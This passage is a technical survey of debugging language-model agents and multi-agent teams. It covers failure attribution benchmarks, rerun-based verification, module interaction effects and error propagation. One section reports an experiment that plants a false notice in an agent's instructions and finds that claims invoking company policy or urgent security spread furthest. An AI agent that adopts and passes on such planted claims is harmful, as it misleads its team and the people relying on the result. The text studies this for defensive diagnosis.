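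The other three modules may still contain faults. Perfect perception could raise the success rate by as much as 19 percentage points, and planning is a plausible second cause of failure. If perfect planning raises the success rate from 40% to 52%, the developer needs about 270 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Giving the agent the same 100 tasks in every condition can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose that with perfect planning, 15 tasks change from failure to success and 3 change the other way. An imbalance this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so planning would now count too. If 30 tasks change one way and 18 the other, the net gain is still 12 points, but the imbalance would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Agents that behave very differently from run to run tend to give the second kind of result, so reusing tasks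 saves fewer runs with them.

The substitute should receive only what the real module receives. Suppose the planner sends memory a request for "the customer's address" without specifying which customer. A person standing in for memory who knows the task would supply the right address, and the agent would succeed more often even though the fault is in the planner. A person who sees only the request would report that it is ambiguous.

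After repairing memory, the developer should repeat the other replacements, because better planning may help more once the planner has correct facts. Measuring such combined effects requires replacing modules together.

### Searching a trace for the first wrong step

Suppose one of the failed runs has 64 steps, and the developer can check whether the agent's state was correct after any given step. Six checks are then enough to find the step that first made it wrong, because each check halves the number of candidates and 2⁶ = 64. If the state goes wrong at step 23, the search proceeds as follows:

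| Check | State after step | Result | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Wrong | 1–32 |
| 2 | 16 | Correct | 17–32 |
| 3 | 24 | Wrong | 17–24 |
| 4 | 20 | Correct | 21–24 |
| 5 | 22 | Correct | 23–24 |
| 6 | 23 | Wrong | 23 |

This binary search assumes that once the state is wrong, it stays wrong. That assumption fails for an agent that corrects its own mistakes. Suppose the agent stores a wrong date at step 10, corrects it at step 35, and then misreads a price at step 50, which makes the run fail. The check after step 32 finds the wrong date, so the search discards the second half of the trace and ends at step 10. If the developer corrected the date at step 10 and reran the agent, it would probably still misread the price, which would show that the wrong date didn't cause the failure.

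When a failure comes from an omission, there may be no step at which the agent's state becomes wrong. If the agent never looks up an exchange rate it needs, for example, the developer has to decide when it should have had the rate, and people may reasonably disagree about that.

Unreliable checks are a problem too. If a language model judges the state correctly 90% of the time, all six checks will be right only 53% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent judgments at each point raises this to 84% but requires 18 judgments instead of six. The gain would be smaller if the judgments share mistakes, as they may when they come from the same model.

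### Failure attribution and the Who&When benchmark

Failure attribution means identifying the module or agent, and the step, that caused a failure. Much recent work tries to automate this for teams of language-model agents. The standard test for this work is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Its Hand-Crafted subset has 58 runs from Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of agents, and its Algorithm-Generated subset has 126 runs from teams that a program assembled.

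Human annotators labelled each run with a responsible agent and a decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps allowed to change. If several errors qualified, the annotators chose the earliest. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. Step accuracy is usually lower, because a run may have four agents and 50 steps.

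Some studies also give the method the correct answer to the agents' task. This makes it easier to see what went wrong, but a developer investigating a complaint about a live system often doesn't have that answer.

The benchmark came with three baseline methods. In "all at once", a language model receives the whole log and identifies the agent and step responsible for the failure. In "step by step", the model receives the log gradually and judges after each step whether the decisive error has occurred. In "binary search", it repeatedly judges which half of the log contains the error.

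Later methods look more closely at how mistakes spread. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which starts from the visible failure and traces the information behind it back through the run. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. A language model then judges which of up to four candidate steps, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

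*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines handoffs, where one step uses information from another. In one example, a program correctly reports that two US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu, are the farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. A record of dependencies shows only that the final answer came from the program's output through this agent. BLADE also checks whether each agent used its source correctly. In four sets of runs, adding these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points over using dependencies alone.

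Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that stronger models have also improved the results of simple prompts. The table compares percentage results obtained without the reference answer. The first five rows are from Liao and colleagues.

| Method | Hand-Crafted, agent | Hand-Crafted, step | Algorithm-Generated, agent | Algorithm-Generated, step |
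|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once (2025) | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step (2025) | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search (2025) | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| BLADE with the decision model Jev | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| Direct prompt to Claude Opus 5 | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

On the Algorithm-Generated runs, none of the 2025 baselines found the exact step more often than random choice. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, did about as well with a direct prompt as EMFA did with the much older GPT-4o. But the percentages for Opus 5 imply test sets of only 28 Hand-Crafted and 63 Algorithm-Generated runs, so one Hand-Crafted run changes the score by 3.6 percentage points.

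*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy on the whole benchmark. Its method, also called DeFA, combines a map of dependencies with a second map of how suspected errors spread. With the model GLM-5.2, it reached 72.3% agent accuracy and 52.7% step accuracy over all 184 runs. Pooling the two subsets gives a step accuracy of about 45% for EMFA and 47% for BLADE, though the three methods used different models. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, where a developer most needs help, DeFA's step accuracy was only 17.2%.

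Exact step accuracy may exaggerate the differences between methods for a developer who will read the nearby part of the log anyway. In Deng and colleagues' tests with GLM-5.2, the simple "all at once" prompt named the exact step in 17.9% of runs, but came within one step in 46.7% and within three in 68.5%. The figures for DeFA were 52.7%, 57.1% and 71.7%. Many of the simple prompt's errors were only one step off, perhaps because the model miscounted.

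Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report evidence in *DoVer* that counting is part of the problem. When they numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Hand-Crafted runs rose from 6% to 24%. The model had the reference answer both before and after the change, so these two scores can be compared with each other but not with those in the table above.

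### Failures made on purpose

Labelling real failures is slow, and nobody can be sure a label is right without rerunning the agents. *AgenTracer* instead collects failures with known causes by inserting faults into successful runs and replaying failed runs with corrections. It then trains a small attribution model on these runs.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each created by exactly replaying the first part of a successful run, inserting an error, and letting the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a run only if the error changes the outcome from success to failure. *Who&When Pro* covers 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error, with tasks that involve text, images and video.

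Scores are much higher on these runs. Without the reference answer, DeFA with GLM-5.2 reached 85.4% agent accuracy on 89 text runs and 80.3% step accuracy on 300. BLADE's results varied with the system that produced the runs:

| System in Who&When Pro | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN, in which agents debate | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| MetaGPT, in which agents work in sequence | 65.4% | 65.4% |

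BLADE's step accuracy was 31.0% on the Hand-Crafted runs in Who&When, which also come from Magentic-One. Length probably explains part of the gap, since step accuracy fell to 56.1% on the Magentic-One runs in Pro with more than seven agent steps. An inserted error may also be easier to recognize because the rest of the run was going well, whereas a natural failure often contains several mistakes.

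The logs can also reveal which step caused the failure. Magentic-One's orchestrator records its instructions in a ledger. In 636 of the 811 runs that Guo and colleagues used, the inserted step was the only one that didn't match its ledger entry, so a method could find it by comparing the two texts, without analyzing the failure. Guo and colleagues removed the revealing fields before testing any method, and "all at once" still had a step accuracy of 78.7%, so a method can score high without those fields. Scores from different studies are comparable only if each study removed them.

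No simple strategy works best on all of these runs. Binary search had a step accuracy of 37.0% on the MetaGPT runs, compared with 54.3% for "all at once", but on the Hand-Crafted runs it tied with BLADE for the highest step accuracy.

### Testing a suspected cause with DoVer

All these methods end with a hypothesis about the cause. Even EMFA's final check, which its creators call counterfactual verification, is a model's judgment about what a correction would have done. DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", makes the correction and runs the agents again. It works in four steps:

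1. Divide the run into trials, each of which starts when the agents make a new plan.
2. Ask a language model to propose a faulty step in each trial.
3. Turn each proposal into an edit, either to the overall plan or to an instruction that the orchestrator gives another agent.
4. Restore the team's state just before that step, apply the edit and let the agents continue. Do this three times.

Ma and colleagues implemented DoVer for Magentic-One using AGDebugger's saved states. DoVer tests a hypothesis about the cause of a failure by editing an instruction and rerunning the system three times. If at least two reruns succeed, the hypothesis is validated. If fewer succeed, but at least two follow the edited instruction and get measurably closer to a solution, it is partially validated. If the agents follow the instruction but make little or no progress, it is refuted. Other results are inconclusive,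 usually because the agents didn't carry out the instruction.

| Source of tasks | Trials edited | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks in Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

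One refuted hypothesis was that the web agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, but the agent had already opened it, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, DoVer instructed the web agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Ma and colleagues then gave it a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files. After these changes, DoVer's edits solved three previously inconclusive cases.

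Those two changes are full repairs because they also apply to future runs. Editing a message fixes only that run. To repair the agent, the developer has to change whatever produced the bad message, such as the orchestrator's prompt, and check that other tasks still work.

As with edits in AGDebugger, some reruns might have succeeded without the edit, and the main experiments don't include unedited reruns from the same points. Luck probably accounts for few of the validated hypotheses on the Who&When tasks, because Magentic-One originally solved only 5 of 57. Magentic-One had solved 19 of the 45 easier GAIA tasks, so another attempt might well have worked on the ones it failed.

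Ma and colleagues compared their method with two methods that let the agents criticize and revise their final answer. Neither of those two methods solved any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. This suggests that the timing of the correction within the run matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of retrying the middle of the task.

Even with a proper control, a rescue shows only that the edit was enough to prevent the failure. A more detailed instruction can compensate for a weak web agent, just as an overly helpful substitute can hide a planner's fault. A hypothesis about the right step may also be refuted because the correction was poor.

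### What happens inside a model that attributes a failure

In the October 2026 study that produced the Opus 5 results, Zheng and colleagues asked whether smaller models fail at attribution because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it in their answers. They ran seven open-weight models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on logs from Who&When. They took the activations at the last token of each step and trained a linear probe on them to distinguish the labelled step from the others. On new logs, they used the step with the highest score as the probe's prediction.

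The probes had higher step accuracy than the best of three prompting methods for every model on both subsets. For Qwen 7B on the Algorithm-Generated runs, the best prompting method reached 14.3% and the probe 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

They then tried to make the models use this information, with a method called grafting. The method uses attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. From training logs, they identified "locator" heads, which tend to attend most strongly to the faulty step when the model is about to answer. They also found "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number the model gives. On a new log, the software takes a vote among the locator heads to select a step, then changes the writer heads' activations to favour that step's number.

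Grafting raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy on the Algorithm-Generated runs to 30.2%, and it beat the best prompt on step accuracy in all 14 combinations of model and subset. Grafting didn't always improve agent accuracy. On the Hand-Crafted runs, Qwen 7B's agent accuracy was 32.1% with grafting and 64.3% with the best prompt.

The probes learned from labelled steps in the same benchmark, while the prompted models had no such training. A probe could therefore have learned where Who&When's decisive errors tend to occur, or which agent tends to make them. Training a probe on only each step's position and agent name would show how well those clues predict the errors, but the study reports no such control. Grafting is better evidence that the models contain useful information because it uses their existing attention patterns, but the researchers also used labelled logs to choose the attention heads.

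A larger model is still the better choice for practical debugging. Opus 5 with a direct prompt had higher step accuracy than any of the probes on both subsets.

### Whether there is one decisive error

All these scores depend on the labels being right. When Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 GAIA runs in Who&When, they judged the labels of 14 to be uncertain, sometimes for more than one reason. Nine runs contained several trials, each with its own mistakes. In five, two agents were both at fault. For example, the orchestrator told the web agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's step accuracy was 53% on the runs with certain labels and 7% on the others.

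The definition of a decisive error causes some of this trouble. It treats a corrected run as either a success or a failure, but an agent that makes random choices has only some probability of success. Suppose an agent makes a vague plan at step 5 and misreads a table at step 20. Correcting the plan leads to success in 55% of reruns, and correcting the misreading in 90%. If "would succeed" means more often than not, both errors are decisive and the label goes to the earlier one, at step 5, although correcting step 20 works much more often. If it means at least 80% of the time, the label goes to step 20.

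A failed run may also have no decisive error. If an agent uses the wrong exchange rate and later adds up the wrong column, either mistake alone can make the answer wrong, so correcting just one won't fix the run.

People also disagree about what the agents should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) describes a run in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code, so the two will blame different steps. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%.

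This disagreement doesn't directly show how much the experts differed over the decisive error, because they could mark as many steps as they liked. Two experts who agree on the most important mistake may still differ over minor ones.

MP-Bench keeps all the experts' answers and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. The method being tested also ranks the steps, and it scores higher when it puts widely marked steps near the top. In one version of the score, each step the method lists adds its number of marks divided by log₂(rank + 1), where rank is the step's position in the method's list, and the total is divided by the best possible total. If three experts marked step 12, two marked step 30 and one marked step 41, a method that lists them as 30, 12, 41 scores 0.92, and one that lists only step 41 scores 0.21.

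With this version of the score, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, averaged 0.58 on runs from Magentic-One and 0.80 on runs from automatically assembled teams, compared with 0.24 and 0.42 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. That seems partly right, since a single label penalizes reasonable alternatives. But MP-Bench measures agreement with experts who read the logs, and no one reran the agents to check whether the steps that all three experts marked were the ones worth correcting.

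They also found that combining answers from different companies' models gave better rankings than asking one model several times. This is useful whatever the benchmark, and a developer can do the same and start with the steps that several models name.

Other benchmarks handle ambiguity differently. Deng and colleagues explain that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them. This is fairer to a method that finds a valid alternative, but it gives no extra credit for finding every acceptable answer. *Fine-MFA* (2026) also scores the evidence a method gives and its account of how the error spread, so a lucky guess at the step isn't enough. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) acknowledges that some of its runs allow other plausible explanations, although it labels the responsible components rather than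 a single decisive step.

Researchers can evaluate a diagnosis without the labels by measuring whether it leads to a better agent. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that uses earlier runs to write instructions for spreadsheet tasks. In four tests on 100 new tasks each, success rates were 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own analysis of failures.

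## When behaviour arises from interactions between modules

Testing modules one at a time works best when a failure has a single source. Some failures come from the way modules affect one another, and a developer can test every module separately without finding them. For debugging, it is most useful to define emergent behaviour narrowly, as behaviour that the modules produce together but that none of them produces when tested alone.

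Emergence is common under this narrow definition. No module can deliver a parcel by itself, so a robot's successful delivery is emergent. A jam in ACT-R's motor system is also emergent when correct rules cause it by sending too many commands at once. Some writers reserve the word for behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts, but the narrow definition doesn't require that. Some emergent failures are easy to predict once someone measures the right property of each module.

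### Two memories that cover for each other

A hypothetical agent has two memories, A and B, that store many of the same facts. It succeeds at 90% of its tasks with both memories, 88% without A, 87% without B and 20% without either.

Removing A costs 2 percentage points and removing B costs 3. If these losses simply added up, removing both would cost 5 points and leave a success rate of 85%. The actual rate is 65 points lower. In general, the interaction effect is

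I = S(neither) − S(A only) − S(B only) + S(both)

where S is the success rate with the memories named. Here it is 20 − 87 − 88 + 90 = −65 points.

If an agent can read the same information from either of two memories, A and B, a developer who removed one memory at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Repairs can mislead in the same way. If both memories contain the same wrong address, correcting it in A may change nothing because the agent can still read it from B.

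With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the 95% interval for this effect is −78 to −52 points, so it would be easy to detect. Detecting smaller interactions takes many more runs. An interaction estimate combines the random error of four success rates instead of two, so measuring it as precisely as the effect of a single removal takes about four times as many runs in total.

Two modules can also depend on each other. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time with both and 20% with only one or neither, the interaction effect is +70 percentage points. Removing either module lowers the success rate by 70 points, and so does removing both. The separate losses add up to twice the joint loss, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the success is due to each module.

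The size of the interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose removing either of two modules halves the success rate from 90% to 45%, and removing both cuts it to 22.5%. The formula gives an interaction of +22.5 points, although removing each module halves the success rate whether or not the other is present. A developer should therefore check whether a modest interaction remains when the rates are compared as ratios. The −65-point interaction would remain, because multiplying the two separate effects also predicts a success rate of about 85%.

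### Two stable modules that oscillate together

In the next invented example, removing either module cures the failure. Let x be how far a robot is to the right of its path, and y how far its steering module has turned it to the right. At each step, the new values are

x′ = 0.5x + ky

y′ = −kx + 0.5y

where k is how strongly each module responds to the other. With no steering, the position module halves the robot's distance from the path at every step. With no position error, the steering returns halfway to the centre at every step. Each module therefore settles when a developer tests it alone.

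To see what they do together, square the two new values and add them. The terms containing xy cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² = (0.25 + k²)(x² + y²)

The combined size of the two errors, √(x² + y²), is therefore multiplied by √(0.25 + k²) at each step. It grows if k² is more than 0.75, which means k above about 0.87. With k at 0.8, it shrinks by about 6% a step. With k at 0.9, it grows by about 3% a step while the robot swings from side to side:

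| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.56 | −1.09 | −0.50 | 0.66 | 1.19 |
| y | 0.00 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.95 | −0.12 |
| Combined size | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.19 |

A real steering system has limits, so the swings would eventually stop growing, but they wouldn't die away.

If the developer replaces either module with a substitute that always returns zero, the other one settles, so the replacement test gives the same result for both. If the modules respond with strengths a and b, the swings grow when ab is more than 0.75. At 0.9 each, the product is 0.81, and lowering either strength to 0.8 reduces it to 0.72 and stops the oscillation. Neither module is faulty unless the interface specifies how strongly each may respond.

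The instability is emergent in the narrow sense, but a developer could predict it by measuring a and b separately and multiplying them. The module tests did not reveal it because they checked only whether each module settled.

### How many combinations to test

An agent with 30 modules has 435 pairs of modules and about a billion subsets. The table assumes 100 runs for each combination and one minute per run.

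| Modules removed together | Combinations | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 2 days |
| Two | 435 | 30 days |
| Three | 4,060 | 9 months |
| Every subset | 1,073,741,824 | 204,000 years |

Testing all 435 pairs of modules is possible for an agent that runs in simulation, but at the usual 5% significance level, about 22 pairs would appear to interact by chance even if none did.

Grouping reduces the number of tests. The developer could divide the modules into six groups of five and remove two groups at a time, which takes 15 tests. If one pair of groups shows a large interaction, testing every pair with one module from each group takes 25 more tests. If the developer assigns groups at random, two backup memories have a 14% chance of landing in the same group. Removing that group would then cause a large drop in success that removing any one member does not, which is a clue that some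 of its members interact. A more serious problem is that removing a group with an essential module, such as perception, reduces success to zero and hides every other effect, so grouping is best for modules that the agent can individually do without. Grouping can also miss two interactions that cancel out, one harmful and one helpful.

The developer can avoid fixed groups by removing three random modules in each run. A particular pair will then be missing together in about 7 of 1,000 runs. That could be enough to notice an effect as large as 65 points, provided that the third removal doesn't usually break the agent, but it is too few for subtle effects. A failure that occurs only when three particular modules are missing has just a 22% chance of appearing in the 1,000 runs.

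Recorded messages show which modules exchange data. If each of the 30 modules communicates with four others, only 60 pairs communicate directly. But testing just those pairs would miss the two memories in the first example, which interact only because the same planner reads both. Including pairs that share a neighbour raises the number to as many as 240, so much of the reduction is lost. The messages also won't show which modules affect each other through a shared file or the outside world.

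### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Developers rarely need to test every combination of modules if most modules affect one another only weakly. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable when the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behaviour in the long run.

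Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building.

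A developer could likewise follow a nearly decomposable agent with a few readings per module. In the steering example, if k were 0.1, the combined error would shrink by 49% a step, almost the same as the 50% for each module alone. But a weak link that makes no difference in a five-minute test may dominate in Simon's long run, say after a week, so short tests can't rule out slow interactions.

Simon also gives an example of how much local feedback can shorten a search. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Opening it by trying combinations at random would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only 500 if each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. Module tests give a developer similar feedback, but only for faults that a module shows by itself. In the example with two memories, removing either one would give the developer hardly any signal.

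Very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but Simon thought they were common in nature because complex systems evolve faster from stable parts. He allowed that the systems people know might also seem hierarchical because others are too hard to observe and understand. He noted an exception to near-decomposability in economies, where consumption is strongly linked to most industries. Working memory probably plays a similar role in a cognitive architecture, since most modules read from it or write to it.

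Later writers have questioned how widely Simon's idea applies. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his account of social systems significantly incomplete because it leaves out the later theory of complex adaptive systems. Konrad Hinsen writes in a blog post that the hierarchical structure Simon described is uncommon in software and that today's development tools don't seem to support it. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent is nearly decomposable just because its code has separate modules.

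### Thórisson's densely coupled systems

Thórisson (2009), in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I*, argues that minds are large, heterogeneous and densely coupled, and that studying the parts of such a system separately leaves out important connections. He distinguishes the density of coupling (the number of connections) from its tightness (how rigid they are), so a system can be both densely and loosely coupled.

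His evidence comes from building robots and conversational agents, some with more than 80 modules. In two of these systems, most modules received messages from more than two others, and the set of modules that received a message changed with the agent's overall state. A record of message flow made while a robot played a board game might therefore omit connections it used in conversation. Removing any one module also broke the system, so single removals would have shown only that every module was essential.

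Thórisson reports that loosely coupled modules often interact in complex and infrequent ways that developers struggle to understand, and that these problems grow exponentially with the size of the system. This is his judgement as an experienced builder, and he gives no counts of faults. Whether the growth is exponential depends on how many modules a typical interaction involves. Adding a 31st module to an agent adds 30 pairs of modules, an increase of 7%, but doubles the number of subsets of any size.

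He also predicted that hand-built systems would never achieve general intelligence and that architectures would have to build much of themselves. Language-model agents have since gained broad abilities with mostly hand-written control code, although one could call the model's training a kind of self-construction. His point about infrequent interactions doesn't depend on that prediction, and it applies to any agent with many modules.

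### Cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, who helped to design OpenCog, thinks general intelligence needs close interaction between modules. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2018) defines cognitive synergy as a dynamic in which several cognitive processes control one system and help each other when they get stuck. For example, a reasoning process with too many possible next steps might use memory to find which steps worked in similar cases. Roughly, his formal model says there is synergy when a detour through another process takes less effort than continuing alone.

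Suppose the reasoner would need 100 seconds to finish alone. Passing the problem to memory takes 5 seconds, searching takes 30, and returning the result takes another 5, so using memory saves 60 seconds. If the reasoner never detects that it is stuck, or the returned case loses an important detail, the agent will fail even though both processes pass their own tests, so the developer also needs to test the handover between them.

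In the talk *Does the Future of AGI Lie in Cognitive Synergy?*, Goertzel contrasts AI components with the parts of the brain, which evolved together. Separate research communities usually develop the AI components, base them on different theories and tune them for different tasks, so it is difficult to get them to support each other.

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) propose a stronger version of cognitive synergy, which they call "tricky" because it depends sensitively on the details of the system. In their simplified example, a system with all ten components has human-level intelligence, one with eight is severely impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. Under tricky cognitive synergy, a much simpler program built for a particular task will also outperform the six-component system at that task, so any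 test of partial progress would favour the simpler program.

If Goertzel and Wigmore are right, poor performance by a partial system reveals little about its components, which may all work. But a bad design would also be expected to perform poorly, so their hypothesis makes it hard to discover that a project has gone wrong. They say they have proved nothing and would welcome a good intermediate test.

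Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that the same sensitivity exists inside modules. A slight improvement in behaviour may require a large change in the mechanism, so developers who adjust one setting at a time could get stuck. He suggested asking to see both what a system could do and how it had learned to do it. Goertzel answered that a programmer could build in the final abilities and have the system reveal them gradually.

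Another commenter, who assessed people with brain injuries, described a similar problem in diagnosis. Planning needs several mental processes, so a test can reliably show that a patient plans badly without showing which process the injury damaged. Goertzel replied that AI is easier to study in this respect because researchers can look inside a system and make small changes. Developers can also avoid testing partial systems by starting with stubs, as Yamakawa recommends.

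### The MAST taxonomy of failures

Most of the recent evidence on interaction failures comes from teams of language-model agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by closely analysing 150 traces with expert annotators. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then used a language model to apply the taxonomy to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks.

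MAST has 14 types of failure in three categories: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Misalignment between agents, which includes ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification, accounts for about a third of the labelled failures.

This is only a rough measure of how often interaction causes failure. The labels describe what went wrong in a trace, but nobody changed an agent or a message to confirm the cause. The categories also overlap. MAST classifies repeated steps and lost conversation history as design issues, but both can result from how agents pass work to each other.

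The share would also change with the type of system. MAST's traces come from teams that share a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private information, and finds that three of MAST's failure types, including repeated steps, have no counterpart in these systems. These agents fail in other ways, such as when one never discovers that another has a capability it needs.

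*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures among agents that estimate probabilities. In one, agents criticized each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In cases like the first, an agent tested alone might have given the right answer.

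### How errors spread between agents

A team of agents can fail more often than its members without any emergent behaviour. Suppose five agents each do one part of a task, each has a 5% chance of making a mistake, and any mistake spoils the result. The team fails 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If a coordinator catches 80% of the mistakes, the rate falls to about 5%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a similar model, in which a team of n agents that make mistakes independently fails at most n times as often as a single agent.

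The same work cites much larger measured "error amplification" factors, 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. These can't be general ratios of failure rates, because a team can fail 17 times as often as a single agent only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compares several ways of organizing agents, defines two measures. The first is the team's error rate divided by a single agent's, which comes to about 1.1 to 1.3. The second estimates the extra computation caused by coordination failures, and the larger figures are probably values of this measure. The first is the right measure for a developer who wants to know how many more wrong answers a team gives.

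Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked how a single false claim spread through teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted the agents that relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, even in some teams with a reviewer.

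How far a claim spread depended heavily on which agent it started with. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, a claim that started with the central agent reached the whole team. A claim that started with a worker reached 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues model the spread much as one would model an infection. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another agent whose messages it reads, and δ the chance that an agent drops it again in a given round. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 elsewhere. While few agents hold the claim, their number is multiplied in each round by roughly

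(1 − δ) + βρ(A)

where ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network of messages feeds back on itself. If this factor is above 1, the claim spreads.

In a team of five agents that all read each other, ρ(A) is 4. With β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the values that Xie and colleagues fitted for teams of this type, the factor is about 2.5. As in the steering example, growth depends on the connections as well as on the individual modules. In a strict one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the formula never predicts growth, even though a claim can still pass from the first agent to the last.

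The experiment may exaggerate how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because agents tend to trust their instructions. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in less than 12% of runs in most settings. Claims that appealed to company policy or an urgent security problem usually reached it.

More capable models may not solve the problem. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, teams of large models reach near-total consensus and correct few errors, while smaller models remain more independent. The paper suggests this is because larger models argue more persuasively, so other agents are more likely to defer to them.

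### Predicting a team's behaviour from its agents

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a method called REPA to test whether researchers can predict how an error spreads by measuring each agent separately. If so, the interactions between agents are more predictable than the strongest claims about emergence suggest. They ran teams of agents on the same questions with and without an inserted error, and had a language model score how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores they estimated how strongly each agent passes on different types of error.

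REPA then multiplies the estimates along each route through the network of messages and adds the results across routes. If one agent passes on half of a change and the next passes on 80% of what it receives, the model predicts that 40% will reach the end of that route.

On new questions, REPA's predictions of which conditions would be most sensitive to errors had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Predicting the final change directly from the inserted error gave 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26.

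The same approach can help find a fault. Suppose one agent's performance score falls by 0.5, and the score of the next agent, which uses its output, falls by 0.6. If a fall of 0.5 in the first normally causes a fall of 0.4 in the second, the first agent's decline leaves only 0.2 of the second's unexplained, so the developer should start with the first. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function, this method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose score fell most. In a repair test, restoring the original instructions of the agent that REPA selected raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged team's 32%.

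This is good evidence that much of the spread of errors is predictable from the parts. But REPA adds effects together, so it can't represent two memories when each can compensate for errors in the other. It would predict that the harm from errors in both equals the sum of the harm from each error alone, which is incorrect in the first example.

Yu and colleagues also found that an error in the information shared by all agents lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, while an error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. That difference doesn't prove an interaction effect, since five separate losses of 4 points would add up to 20. To measure the interaction, researchers would have to give the error to the same agents separately and together.

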